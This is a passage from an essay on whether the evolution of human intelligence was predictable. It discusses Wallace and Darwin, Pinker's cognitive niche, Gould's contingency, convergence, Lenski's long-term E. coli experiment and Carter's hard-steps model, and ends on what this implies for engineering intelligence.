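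Ganguli's comparison of brains with machines shows how much such a theory would still have to explain. A large language model trains on about ten trillion words, roughly 100,000 times the hundred million or so that a person hears or reads. The brain runs on 20 watts, while training a model can take tens of megawatts. Ganguli conjectures that people need less data partly because adults put lessons in order for children, and that the brain uses less power partly because it relies on slow, unreliable components that are just good enough together. He calls the abilities of current systems "mysterious", even though engineers can read every connection strength in them.

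## Whether evolutionary theory predicts human intelligence

Physicists have no theory that predicts achievement from matter, but biologists have a theory that explains the abilities of living things. Natural selection spreads traits that help their owners survive and reproduce, so someone who knew how early humans lived might hope to work out how intelligent they needed to be. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Charles Darwin, tried this and concluded that early humans were far more intelligent than they needed to be.

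Wallace made the argument briefly in an 1869 review of Charles Lyell's books on geology, and at more length in an 1870 essay, *The Limits of Natural Selection as Applied to Man*. Prehistoric people, and living peoples without writing or cities, had brains nearly as large as those of Europeans, but Wallace thought their daily lives took little more thought than an animal's. Natural selection can improve an organ only as far as the improvement is useful at the time. He wrote that it should therefore have given early humans "a brain a little superior to that of an ape", but they had one only slightly inferior to a philosopher's. He concluded that a higher intelligence had guided human evolution, much as people guide the evolution of their crops and livestock.

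Wallace had warned Darwin to expect something like this, and Darwin replied that he hoped Wallace had not murdered too completely "your own and my child". Darwin wrote "No" in the margin of his copy of the review and underlined it three times.

Wallace had derived a prediction from the theory, found it false, and blamed the theory. But he had also assumed that a forager's life is mentally easy, and that a brain can do only what it evolved to do. Darwin rejected both assumptions in *The Descent of Man* (1871). He argued that people had used their wits to invent weapons, tools and traps, and that those who did this best would have left more children. He thought that once people had the beginnings of language, using it would have improved the brain further. And he suggested that abstract thought might be an incidental result of other advanced faculties, in which case it need not have been useful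 to foragers.

Wallace had spent twelve years in the Amazon and the Malay Archipelago, and he thought more highly of the minds of the people he met there than most Victorians did. But he underrated how much intelligence their way of life required. Others have since reasoned in a similar way. *The evolution of language by sexual selection*, for example, states that human intelligence seems to go "far beyond the needs of a savannah habitat". But nobody can reliably measure those needs, so a prediction that depends on them is no better than the guess it uses.

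### The cognitive niche

The psychologist Steven Pinker took up Wallace's puzzle in a 2010 paper, *The Cognitive Niche*. He borrowed the title phrase from John Tooby and Irven DeVore, who had used it in 1987 for a way of life that depends on reasoning. Plants and animals evolve defences such as poisons, shells and speed over many generations, and their enemies usually evolve ways around them just as slowly. But a person can think of a trap, or a way to soak the poison out of a root, in an afternoon, which leaves the prey no time to evolve a new defence.

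Pinker thinks this also explains why intelligence, language and cooperation evolved together. Unlike meat, knowledge of how to build a trap stays with the person who shares it. People therefore lose little by trading knowledge, which makes language more valuable. Knowledge and language are both more valuable to people who live among others they can trust. *Psychedelics, Sociality, and Human Evolution* likewise makes the point that intelligence is only part of the niche and that cooperation is at its core.

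Pinker's second hypothesis, meant to account for philosophy, is that people reuse ideas that evolved for physical and social problems. For example, they say that prices rise and that one argument supports another, though nothing is physically moving up or bearing weight. By combining such ideas, they can reason about subjects that foragers never encountered. This is a more detailed version of Darwin's suggestion that abstract thought was a by-product.

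Pinker answers Wallace by identifying many uses for the brain, but his account is much weaker as a prediction. He says that some earlier features of the human line, including grasping hands, group living and a taste for meat, made the niche easier to enter. Chimpanzees have all three. A biologist observing the apes of seven million years ago could have used Pinker's paper to shortlist candidates, but not to predict which would go furthest, when, or how far. If no species had ever entered the niche, the biologist could have explained that too, by saying that large brains use too much energy to be worthwhile.

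The explanation is still a good one, and parts of it can be tested. Wallace's view implies that foragers rarely need abstract reasoning, but researchers have found that Kalahari hunters do need it, for example to infer an animal's condition and likely route from a few faint tracks. Pinker also proposes looking in the human genome for signs of selection on genes that affect thinking. But these tests concern why human intelligence evolved, and a theory can pass them even if it wouldn't have helped anyone predict that intelligence would evolve. Beforehand, the idea could have given a theorist only a reason not to put the chance at zero.

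### The case for unpredictability

The French biologist Jacques Monod thought that no theory could have done better. In *Chance and Necessity* (1970), he argued that a general theory can predict classes of objects, such as atoms or galaxies, but not the existence of a particular pebble. He thought all of life was unpredictable in the same way as the pebble, and wrote that the biosphere is "compatible indeed with first principles, but not deducible from those principles". Mutations supply the raw material of evolution, and they happen by chance, regardless of what the organism needs.

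*Homo sapiens* is certainly like Monod's pebble, in that nobody could have deduced a species with ten fingers, a chin and an appendix. But the question here is whether something, somewhere, would become able to do science. Things with that ability may form a class, as flying animals do, and Monod's argument doesn't settle whether they do.

In *The Nonprevalence of Humanoids* (1964), an attack on astronomers who expected to find intelligent beings on other planets, the palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson conflates the evolution of human-level intelligence with the evolution of *Homo sapiens*. He defines a humanoid as a natural organism about as intelligent as a human, whatever it looks like. He then argues that humans resulted from a long chain of causes and would not exist if the chain had been different. That is true, but it counts against *Homo sapiens* evolving again, not against humanoids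 as he defines them. To rule those out, he would need to show that few other chains lead to a comparable mind. His best evidence is that only one chain on Earth has led to such a mind.

Stephen Jay Gould gave the argument its most famous form in *Wonderful Life* (1989). He imagined rewinding the tape of life and letting it run again, and wrote, "I doubt that anything like *Homo sapiens* would ever evolve again." He called the reason contingency. Blount, Lenski and Losos point out in *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (2018) that he never defined the term formally and that he described the experiment in two ways. In one, life starts again from exactly the same state, and any difference in the result comes from chance. In the other, somebody changes a small detail at the start, and the result differs because of it. This second kind of contingency could exist even in a universe without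 chance. Laplace's calculator would predict everything correctly there, but human forecasters could not, because they never know all the details.

Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012) make the most radical version of the case in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*. To predict how a system will behave, a physicist first decides which quantities matter, such as the position and momentum of every planet. These quantities define a phase space, the set of all states the system could be in, and only then can the physicist write a law for how the system moves through it. Longo and colleagues argue that biologists can't take the first step, because the quantities that matter in biology depend on what parts are used for, and old parts keep gaining new uses as species evolve.

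Kauffman's usual example is the swim bladder, a sac of gas that stops a fish from sinking. It probably evolved from a simple lung. Someone listing the uses of a lung would be unlikely to include buoyancy. Once fish had swim bladders, parasites could evolve to live in them. The bladder made the parasite possible without causing it, a relation the three call enablement. They hold that no procedure could list in advance every use a part might acquire, so no law can determine the course of evolution.

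They also argue that history matters because evolution can produce only a tiny share of what is possible. Proteins are chains built from twenty standard kinds of amino acid, so a chain 200 units long can take 20<sup>200</sup> forms, or about 10<sup>260</sup>. Longo and colleagues say that if each of the 10<sup>80</sup> particles in the universe made a new protein in every Planck time, the shortest interval that physicists usually consider meaningful, making every such protein once would take 10<sup>39</sup> times the lifetime of the universe. That figure seems far too low. About 10<sup>61</sup> Planck times have passed so far, enough to make 10<sup>141</sup> proteins, so making them all would take 10<sup>119</sup> lifetimes. Their conclusion holds with either figure, since most possible proteins will never exist.

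Broad's archangel could still work out the odds, since he follows atoms and needs no list of uses. Longo and colleagues accept that physics can explain how a heart works once it has evolved. They object to a science that would predict evolution in terms of functions, but they ask more of it than a forecaster needs. A forecaster can predict eyes without listing every possible use of every part. It is enough to think of seeing and notice that light carries information about the surroundings. Longo and colleagues mention the "stunning similarity" between the eyes of octopuses and vertebrates, which evolved separately, as a sign that evolution isn't simply random. The believer in Yudkowsky's dialogue had also thought of the right function, but had no good way to tell how likely it was.

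### What has evolved more than once

Biologists speak of convergence when separate lineages evolve similar features. Conway Morris (2010), in *Evolution*, takes convergence as evidence that evolution is as predictable as any other science, and holds that "something very like a human is an evolutionary inevitability". He points out that flight evolved at least twice, and perhaps four times, among the group of dinosaurs that includes the birds, and that a single-celled parasite living in the guts of worms has evolved the form of a tapeworm, with segments and attachment structures. He also notes that many parts of the nervous system existed before nerves did. Acetylcholine, which carries signals between nerve cells in animals, is eighty times more concentrated in the growing tips of bamboo than in a rat's brain.

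A list of cases in which evolution repeated itself can't show how often it does so, because nobody has counted the cases in which it didn't. The microbiologist Zachary Blount makes this objection in his doctoral dissertation, *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (2011). He calls Conway Morris's surveys informal and says they lack an unbiased way to measure how common convergence is. He prefers a 2006 study by Geerat Vermeij, who examined 78 major innovations and found that 55 had evolved more than once and 23 apparently only once. Those 23 tend to be much older, so some may also have evolved in other lineages that left no trace. Even Vermeij's count depends on which innovations are included and how alike two must be to count as the same one.

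Convergence also depends on where the lineages start. Anole lizards on four large Caribbean islands have separately evolved similar sets of specialists for different habitats, such as twigs or tree trunks. Day geckos on islands in the Indian Ocean had similar opportunities but specialized differently. To get grubs out of dead wood, woodpeckers chisel holes and use their tongues, while the aye-aye, a lemur, gnaws holes and uses a long thin finger. Blount and colleagues reviewed many such cases and laboratory experiments, and concluded that close relatives often evolve the same solution and that different outcomes become more likely as lineages grow further apart.

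Conway Morris's article ends just as it reaches intelligence, with a brief mention of crows, but that part of the case is fairly strong. The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived about 320 million years ago and was probably not very bright. New Caledonian crows make hooked tools from twigs, and in 2002 Alex Weir, Jackie Chappell and Alex Kacelnik reported that a captive crow, Betty, had bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food. Other researchers later found that wild-caught crows of this species bend their twigs anyway, so Betty may have had less to work out than people thought. Irene Pepperberg taught a grey parrot named Alex to name about fifty objects and to say how many there were in groups of up to six. Some dolphins in Western Australia wear sponges on their snouts for protection while they search the sea floor, a habit calves pick up from their mothers.

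Octopuses are the most distant case, since their ancestors split from ours more than 500 million years ago, when no animal had much of a brain. In Indonesia, divers have filmed octopuses carrying coconut shell halves across the seabed to hide in later.

Birds can do all this with small brains because their neurons are tightly packed. The pallium is the part of the forebrain that includes the cortex in mammals. Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues reported in 2016 that a blue-and-yellow macaw has more neurons in its pallium than a macaque monkey has in its cortex, although the macaw's brain is much smaller.

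Two papers published in *Science* in February 2025 examined how far the brain circuits of birds and mammals evolved separately. Eneritz Rueda-Alaña and colleagues compared the development of sensory circuits in chicks, mice and geckos. These circuits have similar layouts and functions in birds and mammals, so some biologists had thought that both groups inherited them from a common ancestor. But the team found that the corresponding neurons form at different times and in different regions of the embryo, and turn on different genes as they mature. This suggests that the two groups evolved similar circuits independently. Bastienne Zaremba and colleagues compared cell types, and their results were more mixed. Chickens share most of their inhibitory neurons, which quiet other cells, with mammals and reptiles. The excitatory neurons outside the hippocampus have diverged, though some still resemble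 particular mammalian types. So the new circuits seem to have evolved partly from old components. Neither team studied intelligence directly, and findings about a chick's sensory circuits may not apply to the abilities a crow uses to make a hooked tool.

Altogether this is good evidence that evolution tends to produce clever animals, at least once it has produced animals with neurons. An observer of the early hominids could have seen much of this evidence, but he would have seen no crow whose tools were much better than those of its distant ancestors. Humans improve their techniques generation after generation, which biologists call cumulative culture. On the scale that leads to iron and telescopes, it has arisen once. *The origins of human cumulative culture* reports that most of the mental traits proposed to explain this, such as teaching and understanding other minds, have been found to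 some degree in other species, with humans at the high end. That makes the human case seem less mysterious, but it is still the only one on that scale.

Explanations of why other species did not evolve humanlike intelligence are plausible but, like Pinker's, come after the fact. Dolphins have no hands and cannot light a fire, and an octopus mother dies at about the time her eggs hatch, so she teaches her young nothing. If another species had passed through whatever bottleneck there is, it would give different reasons why the rest had not.

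The fact that technological intelligence evolved only once is also weaker evidence against its predictability than it seems. The anoles rarely evolved the same specialist twice on one island, apparently because the first had already filled the niche. The first technological species may likewise prevent a second, and its members will ask why they are alone long before a second has time to evolve. But this explains only why no second has appeared since humans. Clever animals lived for many millions of years before humans without a technological competitor, and none became technological. Perhaps the transition is a hard step, one that usually takes longer than a planet stays habitable, or perhaps the last few prerequisites had only recently come together.

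### Twelve populations of bacteria

Gould regretted that nobody could replay the tape. The year before his book appeared, Richard Lenski had begun an experiment that came close, using the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. He started twelve populations from the same strain and put them in identical flasks with a little glucose to eat. Every day since then, his laboratory has moved one percent of each population to a fresh flask, where the bacteria multiply about a hundredfold until the glucose runs out. That takes between six and seven generations, each a doubling of the population, which adds up to more than two thousand generations a year. Every 500 generations, the researchers freeze a sample of the bacteria, which they can later revive.

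The twelve populations evolved alike in many ways. According to Blount, all twelve came to grow faster on glucose, developed larger cells, and lost the ability to feed on the sugar ribose. Someone who had watched three or four of them would have predicted the rest well.

The flasks also contain citrate, a chemical the original recipe includes for other reasons. *E. coli* normally can't feed on it when oxygen is present, and microbiologists use this inability to identify the species. Shortly before generation 31,500, one population produced bacteria that could live on citrate, though poorly. Bacteria that used it better became dominant after generation 33,000, and the population grew several times larger. By 2018 the populations had passed 65,000 generations, and none of the other eleven had evolved the ability.

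Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, investigated why the ability took so long to evolve. It might have required one extremely rare mutation, which could have occurred in any of the twelve populations at any time. Or it might have required a more ordinary mutation that worked only in bacteria that already had certain others. The researchers could test this by reviving frozen samples from different points in the population's history. If a single rare mutation was responsible, bacteria from every sample should be equally likely to evolve the ability again, whereas if earlier mutations were needed, bacteria from later samples should be more likely to evolve it.

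The researchers kept some of the revived bacteria on the old daily routine. They spread others in huge numbers on plates where citrate was almost the only food, and waited for colonies. They found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original strain, or among another 9 trillion cells descended from 60 bacteria sampled during the first 15,000 generations. Bacteria from later samples evolved the ability significantly more often, though still rarely. So something had happened in that population, well before anyone noticed a change, that made the ability easier to evolve.

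Blount later traced the key step to a copying error. *E. coli* already has a gene for a protein that brings citrate into the cell, but keeps it switched off when there is oxygen. In one bacterium, a stretch of DNA containing the gene was duplicated, and one copy landed next to a switch that stays on. The preparation for this step is harder to identify. *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* describes work suggesting that the bacteria had first adapted to feeding on acetate, a waste product of their neighbours. Taking in citrate had harmed their ancestors, but after this change it was slightly useful.

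Conway Morris accepted that this population had needed a run of luck, but called it "of only parochial relevance", because most other microbes can live on citrate, and *E. coli* in the wild sometimes acquires the ability by picking up loose rings of DNA that carry the gene. His objection is fair if the question is whether anything would ever live on citrate. It is weaker for human-level intelligence, which nothing else is known to have and which no species can acquire from another.

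Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016) made a more direct challenge in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*. They left *E. coli* for a week or more at a time with citrate and little or no other food, and obtained 46 independent citrate-using mutants. The first steps took as few as 12 generations, the later improvements took fewer than 100, and the mutations were of the same kinds that Lenski's group had found. Van Hofwegen and colleagues concluded that the evolution of citrate use had been rare only because of the conditions in Lenski's experiment.

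In *Reinterpreting Long-Term Evolution Experiments*, a commentary, Roth and Maisnier-Patin (2016) explained how this could work. The first improvement may be a simple duplication of the citrate gene and the DNA around it. Such duplications are common, but cells lose them easily, and carrying them burdens the cell. In Lenski's flasks they help only in the hours between the glucose running out and the next transfer, after which the bacteria must compete on glucose again. A week without a transfer gives a slightly better citrate eater time to multiply and improve. Selection for an ability can therefore produce it far sooner than it would arise as a by-product. Some writers think this also partly explains why human abilities rose so quickly.

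Blount and Lenski replied on Lenski's blog that neither the speed of the new results nor the criticism of contingency undermined their findings, and the biology blog Sandwalk (2016) agreed. They seem to be right about contingency. Van Hofwegen and colleagues estimated that, without selection for citrate use, about 1 in 10<sup>14</sup> cells would get the necessary mutations together. Lenski's twelve populations produced roughly 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> cells before the first citrate users appeared, so on that estimate a single success is unremarkable and requires no special history. But if history didn't matter, the early samples should have succeeded as often as the late ones in the replays, and they did not. The ability's rapid evolution under other conditions doesn't explain that difference.

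The challengers' own explanation also depends partly on history. Most of their mutants came from a different strain, K-12. They got only weak citrate users from Lenski's strain, because it is missing five letters of DNA. Without them, it fails to switch on a second protein, which recovers a nutrient that the cell gives up in exchange for citrate. *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* contains the same group of objections, and the difference between the strains is again central. If Lenski had happened to choose another strain in 1988, he might have seen several populations start using citrate within a few years. That is Gould's second kind of contingency, in which a small difference at the start changes the result.

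The dispute shows how much a forecast depends on the conditions. A biologist in 1988 could have known that the change was possible, because Barry Hall had obtained citrate-eating *E. coli* by accident six years earlier, while trying to breed bacteria that ate something else. That biologist could have predicted success with some confidence given the right strain and a week between transfers, but would have struggled to give even rough odds for Lenski's own flasks. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues still wrote in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (2018) that it was unclear why the ability took so long to evolve and why only one population had it.

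The observers of the early hominids had much less evidence, with no earlier case and no frozen samples to study. They were somewhat like someone looking at the twelve flasks at generation 30,000. One population was already better prepared than its ancestors to evolve the ability to live on citrate, but it could not yet do so, and its appearance did not reveal the difference. The sceptic would have been wrong to take that as proof that nothing was about to happen, though he would have been right about the other eleven populations, which went more than 30,000 further generations without evolving the ability.

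## What our own existence says about how likely intelligence was

In Lenski's experiment, citrate eaters did not evolve in eleven of the flasks. Nobody can make a similar count of living planets where intelligence did not evolve, because biologists have studied life only on Earth, where intelligence did evolve.

The physicist Brandon Carter (1983), in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, used a mousetrap to explain why this matters. A farmer is losing wheat from his barn and suspects either mice or rats. He sets a trap and catches a mouse. This seems to incriminate the mice, but the trap is too small for a rat, so unless mice were very scarce, he would have caught one whichever animal was eating the wheat. Similarly, whether intelligence evolves on most planets that have life or on one in a trillion, everyone who studies the history of their own planet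 finds that intelligence evolved there. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because the place observers come from is always one where observers evolved.

The argument works only if the universe is large. If there were only a hundred planets, each with a one-in-a-trillion chance of producing intelligence, it would be very unlikely that anyone existed, so our existence would be strong evidence against those odds. But the observable universe has something like 10<sup>24</sup> stars, enough for intelligence to arise many times even at those odds.

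How improbable intelligence was is also a separate question from how surprising it was to theorists. Nobody could have guessed how long the R-pentomino in Conway's Game of Life would take to settle, but it takes 1,103 generations every time. If human intelligence was similarly inevitable, theorists missed something that was bound to happen, which is a reason to trust them less about other minds. If it was an unlikely accident, a sceptic who gave the early hominids tiny odds was right, and their success is no reason for him to change his methods.

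### Carter's coincidence

Carter found some evidence of how likely intelligence was by comparing two timescales. Evolution took about four billion years to produce a scientific civilization, and the Sun will burn steadily for about ten billion years in all. The Sun's lifetime depends on gravity and nuclear reactions, which have little to do with mutations or what helps an animal survive. Yet the two timescales differ by a factor of only about two.

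Carter considered how long intelligence would take to evolve, on average, if a planet like Earth stayed habitable forever. If the average were much shorter than the Sun's lifetime, humans should have appeared when the Earth was young. If it were about the same, that would be a coincidence between two unrelated numbers, which Carter thought unlikely in advance because no theory predicted a particular average. If it were much longer, intelligence would not evolve on nearly all such planets before their stars died. On the few where it did, it would usually not appear exceptionally early, so an astronomer there would find, as Carter did, that it had taken a substantial part of the star's lifetime. He concluded that civilizations like ours are exceedingly rare.

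### The hard-steps model

Carter then supposed that evolution has to complete several steps before it can produce a civilization. He ignored easy steps, such as eyes, because evolution would complete them soon enough anyway. That left the hard steps, each of which would be expected to take far longer than a planet stays habitable.

Suppose a hard step takes 100 billion years on average and is equally likely to happen in any year. The chance that it happens within t billion years is 1 − e<sup>−t/100</sup>, which is very close to t/100 when t is small. Doubling the time therefore doubles the chance of one step, and if evolution needs two such steps, it quadruples the chance of both. With n hard steps, the chance of completing them all by time t grows as t<sup>n</sup>. If the steps have to happen in a fixed order, we divide by the number of possible orders, but the chance still grows as t<sup>n</sup>.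 Four of these steps in a fixed order, on a planet that stays habitable for 5.5 billion years, have a chance of about 0.055<sup>4</sup>/24, or one in 2.6 million.

On planets that succeed within a habitable window of length T, the n hard steps are scattered at random over the window, because each step is about equally likely to happen at any moment. The steps divide the window into n + 1 pieces, which all have the same average length, T/(n + 1). The last piece is the time left after the final step. Calculus gives the same answer. The share of successful planets that have finished by time t is (t/T)<sup>n</sup>, so the average finishing time is nT/(n + 1), which leaves T/(n + 1).

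If the Earth's window is 5.5 billion years long and one billion years remain, we can set 5.5/(n + 1) equal to 1, which gives n = 4.5. In general, the estimate is the time used divided by the time left, so it changes a lot when scientists revise the time left:

| Time left (billion years) | Whole window (billion years) | Estimated hard steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 1.0 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| 1.3 | 5.8 | 3.5 |
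| 1.9 | 6.4 | 2.4 |
| 5.5 | 10.0 | 0.8 |

Carter assumed that the Earth would stay habitable for as long as the Sun burned steadily, as in the last row, and concluded that there had been one or two hard steps. This surprised him, because the fossil record seems to show a long series of improvements leading up to humans. He decided that many of them, such as the placenta, had probably been unnecessary, and that a civilization could just as well have arisen among egg-laying animals.

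Climate modellers later found that the slowly brightening Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable for complex life much sooner. Watson (2008) estimated that about a billion years remain and gave a best guess of four hard steps. Carter raised his estimate in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007).

All these estimates come from one planet, which may not be typical. If there were twelve hard steps, the chance of having at least a billion years left would be (4.5/5.5)<sup>12</sup>, or 9%, so twelve is possible. With thirty steps, it would be about 0.2%. If there were only one hard step, 18% of successful planets would have a billion years or less left. The timing is therefore strong evidence only against large numbers of hard steps.

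How much longer Earth will stay habitable is no evidence of how hard each step towards intelligence was. If each step took a thousand times longer on average, the chance of completing four would be a trillion times smaller, but successful planets would still have the same average time left. *Must Early Life Be Easy?* (Hanson 1998) explains this with an example about locks, which *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom 2012) quotes. Someone has one hour to open five locks by trial and error. The locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, and we hear only about people who succeed. In one successful attempt, the times are about 0.005, 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. The two easiest locks take much less time than the others, but the three hardest take similar times. Even a lock that takes a million years on average would take only about a quarter of an hour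 in a successful attempt.

This undermines a popular argument that life must arise easily because it appeared soon after the oceans formed. Suppose the Earth became habitable 4.2 billion years ago, life began 400 million years later, and there are four hard steps in a window of 5.2 billion years. Even if the origin of life is one of the hard steps, life will begin at least that early on 27% of the planets where all four steps happen within the window.

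Hanson and colleagues extended the model in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021). They point out that cancer works in a similar way, since it typically requires six or seven hard mutations, though sometimes as few as two. Here doctors have millions of cases. In 1954 Peter Armitage and Richard Doll noted that death rates from many cancers rise with roughly the sixth power of age, as one would expect if there were seven steps. (The chance of having finished grows as t<sup>7</sup>, so the rate of finishing grows as t<sup>6</sup>.)

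Hanson and colleagues also add "try-once" steps, which either succeed at once or fail for good. For example, a planet might form with the right amount of water or never have it. Such steps can make intelligence much rarer without affecting when it appears, so we can't detect them from the dates. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022), in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, model disasters that can undo completed evolutionary steps. If disasters harm complex life more than simple life, the hard steps tend to cluster towards the present, and there may have been more of them than the simple model suggests.

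### Odds from four dates

In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021), Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues chose four transitions and examined what their dates imply about how long each one usually takes, rather than trying to count the hard steps. The transitions are the origin of life, of eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus), of sexual reproduction, and of intelligence with language. In one version of the calculation, these happened 3.8, 1.8 and 1.2 billion years ago and roughly now, in a 5.2-billion-year window that opened 4.2 billion years ago.

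For each transition, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues started by giving each order of magnitude of the average waiting time the same probability, from the time a fast-growing bacterium takes to divide up to 10<sup>10</sup> billion years. An average between one and ten billion years, for example, was as probable as one between ten and a hundred billion. They then used Bayes' theorem to shift probability towards the averages that best fitted the actual dates. To correct for selection, they calculated how likely the dates were given that all the transitions happened while the Earth was habitable.

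Short averages fit badly, because a transition that took two billion years is unlikely to take ten million on average. But averages far longer than the Earth's lifetime fit reasonably well however long they are, for the same reason that the hardest locks look alike. With all four transitions, the results were:

| Chance of completing all four in time | Belief before using the dates | Belief after |
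|---|---|---|
| Better than 1 in 100 | 18% | 0.03% |
| Better than 1 in 10<sup>12</sup> | 39% | 1.4% |
| Better than 1 in 10<sup>24</sup> | 71% | 11% |

So 89% of the final belief goes to odds so long that humans are probably the only intelligent species in the observable universe.

The most extreme figures depend heavily on the starting beliefs. The dates fit an average wait of a trillion years about as well as one of 10<sup>19</sup> years, so how much belief goes to the longer wait depends on the upper limit of the range, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say they chose arbitrarily. But they also calculate that the limit would have to be as low as about 16 billion years to give even a tenth of the final belief to a better than one in ten chance of all four transitions. They think such a low limit is unreasonable when so little is known about how the transitions happened. That seems right,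 but ignorance doesn't support odds of one in 10<sup>24</sup> either. The calculation is much better at showing that these transitions need not have been easy than at showing how rare they are.

It also assumes that intelligent life elsewhere needs similar transitions, and that once one transition is complete, the next has the same chance of happening each year. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested the second assumption by making two late transitions impossible until there was enough oxygen and, for intelligence, until vertebrates lived on land. This made shorter waits more probable, but the probability that the odds were worse than one in a trillion was still more than 60%.

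### Waiting for the air

Carter could think of no particular reason why humans should have been greatly delayed, so he rejected the idea that intelligence usually evolves quickly. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, reply that there are several geological reasons. Their main example is oxygen. The air contained almost none until 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, and judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need at least 53% of today's level. The air reached that level reliably only about 400 million years ago, after 91% of the Earth's history so far. Open fires, and therefore smelting, need even more. On this view, humans evolved late because the Earth became suitable for them late, and each earlier transition may also have had to wait for suitable conditions.

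Mills and colleagues also question whether a step's having happened only once, the main evidence that it was improbable, shows that it was. The first lineage to make the step may have prevented others from making it, as the first technological species may have done, or other lineages may have made it and left no recognizable fossils. For example, the ancestor of plants and their closest algal relatives acquired its photosynthetic structures by taking in a bacterium more than a billion years ago. Biologists long thought this had happened only once, but an amoeba called *Paulinella* did much the same 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three known species descend from it, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If *Paulinella* had evolved in the distant past and gone extinct, nobody would know that the step had happened twice.

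If oxygen levels first made human life possible 400 million years ago, the estimated number of hard steps since then is 0.4, which is the 0.4 billion years used divided by the roughly one billion years left. So the timing alone gives no reason to think anything between early fish and human engineers was a hard step, though it doesn't rule one out.

This still leaves a coincidence much like Carter's. Oxygen took billions of years to build up, rather than millions or trillions, on a planet that will be habitable for five or six billion. Some models suggest that once photosynthesis had begun to release oxygen, the build-up was only a matter of time. But if it was unlikely to happen before the Sun grew too hot, it was itself a hard step, though a geological one. Mills and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they have offered a testable alternative without disproving the hard-steps model. They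 also grant that their five leading candidates for hard steps are spaced fairly evenly, as the model predicts, with an average gap of 0.84 billion years. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* also mentions that a late arrival may not need luck to explain it, because complexity may require many innovations, each of which takes a while but leads predictably to the next.

Studying other planets could settle much of this, because astronomers can choose which ones to study without knowing whether anything lives there. If the origin of life is a hard step, telescopes should find very few Earth-like planets whose air shows signs of life. If photosynthesis that releases oxygen is the hard step, many planets should show signs of life, but very few of those should have oxygen. If Mills and colleagues are right, planets with life should be common both with and without oxygen, the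 ones with oxygen should be older, and many old planets should also show signs of technology.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues predict that something makes planets around red dwarfs, small stars that can last a trillion years, much less suitable for complex life. By the t<sup>n</sup> rule, a planet that stays habitable 200 times as long has 40,000 times the chance of completing two hard steps, and 1.6 billion times the chance of completing four. They base their inference on the fact that humans nevertheless do not orbit a red dwarf. A second, independent origin of life would be strong evidence that life begins easily. On Earth, biologists could show that a transition was easier than it looks by finding a simple chemical route to life, or fossils of a separate lineage that had made the same step.

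### Whether engineers can expect to succeed

The philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec have argued that since evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, engineers can probably produce it too, and fairly soon. Moravec compares this to flight, which birds and insects had shown to be possible long before people managed it. Shulman and Bostrom reply that the argument works only if evolution could produce intelligence without extraordinary luck. They imagine a universe in which only one in 10<sup>1000</sup> planets with life produces intelligence. If that universe were large enough to contain intelligent beings, their engineers could make the same argument just as confidently, although copying evolution's method would almost certainly fail.

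Some philosophers think we can infer more from our existence than Carter allowed. Under the self-indication assumption, people should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist, other things being equal. If a coin toss decides whether ten people or a thousand come into being, someone who finds that they exist should think the thousand is a hundred times as likely as the ten. In the same way, our existence would favour easy intelligence over the one-in-10<sup>1000</sup> hypothesis by a factor of about 10<sup>1000</sup>. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept that this would overturn their conclusion. But the assumption also implies that people should be practically certain that the universe is infinite before they have looked at the sky, which many find hard to believe.

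Shulman and Bostrom also work out what follows by reasoning as if we were picked at random from all observers. A trait's evolution on Earth is then evidence of how easily it evolves, provided observers could have existed without it. For example, no civilization needs animals that navigate by echoes. Finding them on Earth therefore multiplies the odds that they live on 100% of planets with observers, rather than 1%, by a hundred. The cleverness of octopuses, crows and elephants also counts as evidence, because humans could have evolved without them. So there is still evidence that evolution readily gets from a simple nervous system to a clever animal, even allowing for the fact that we could only find ourselves on a planet where observers evolved.

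It shows less about the rest of the route. Shulman points out three possibilities in a set of slides. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from there, or the step from clever animals to humans may be hard. Or the wormlike ancestor that humans share with octopuses may, by luck, already have had an unusually promising kind of nervous system, which benefited all its descendants. The timing of evolution need not reveal that luck. If the first nervous system to evolve always prevents others from arising, and few designs can be scaled up, most planets reach a dead end quickly.

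The timing limits how many hard steps can separate humans from chimpanzees. If four hard steps occurred in 5.5 billion years, they would typically be about a billion years apart, and the chance that the last two both fell within the past seven million years is about 0.5%. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that at most one has occurred since the two lines split, but one may be enough to make humans extremely rare.

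Even then, intelligence would be hard to evolve but physically possible, since a single working brain shows that matter can produce it. It also need not be hard to engineer. Carter's example of a very hard step is a freely turning wheel, which no animal has evolved, though people have made wheels for thousands of years. An engineer can work on a wheel that is useless until it is finished, but every generation of animals has to survive with the body it has.

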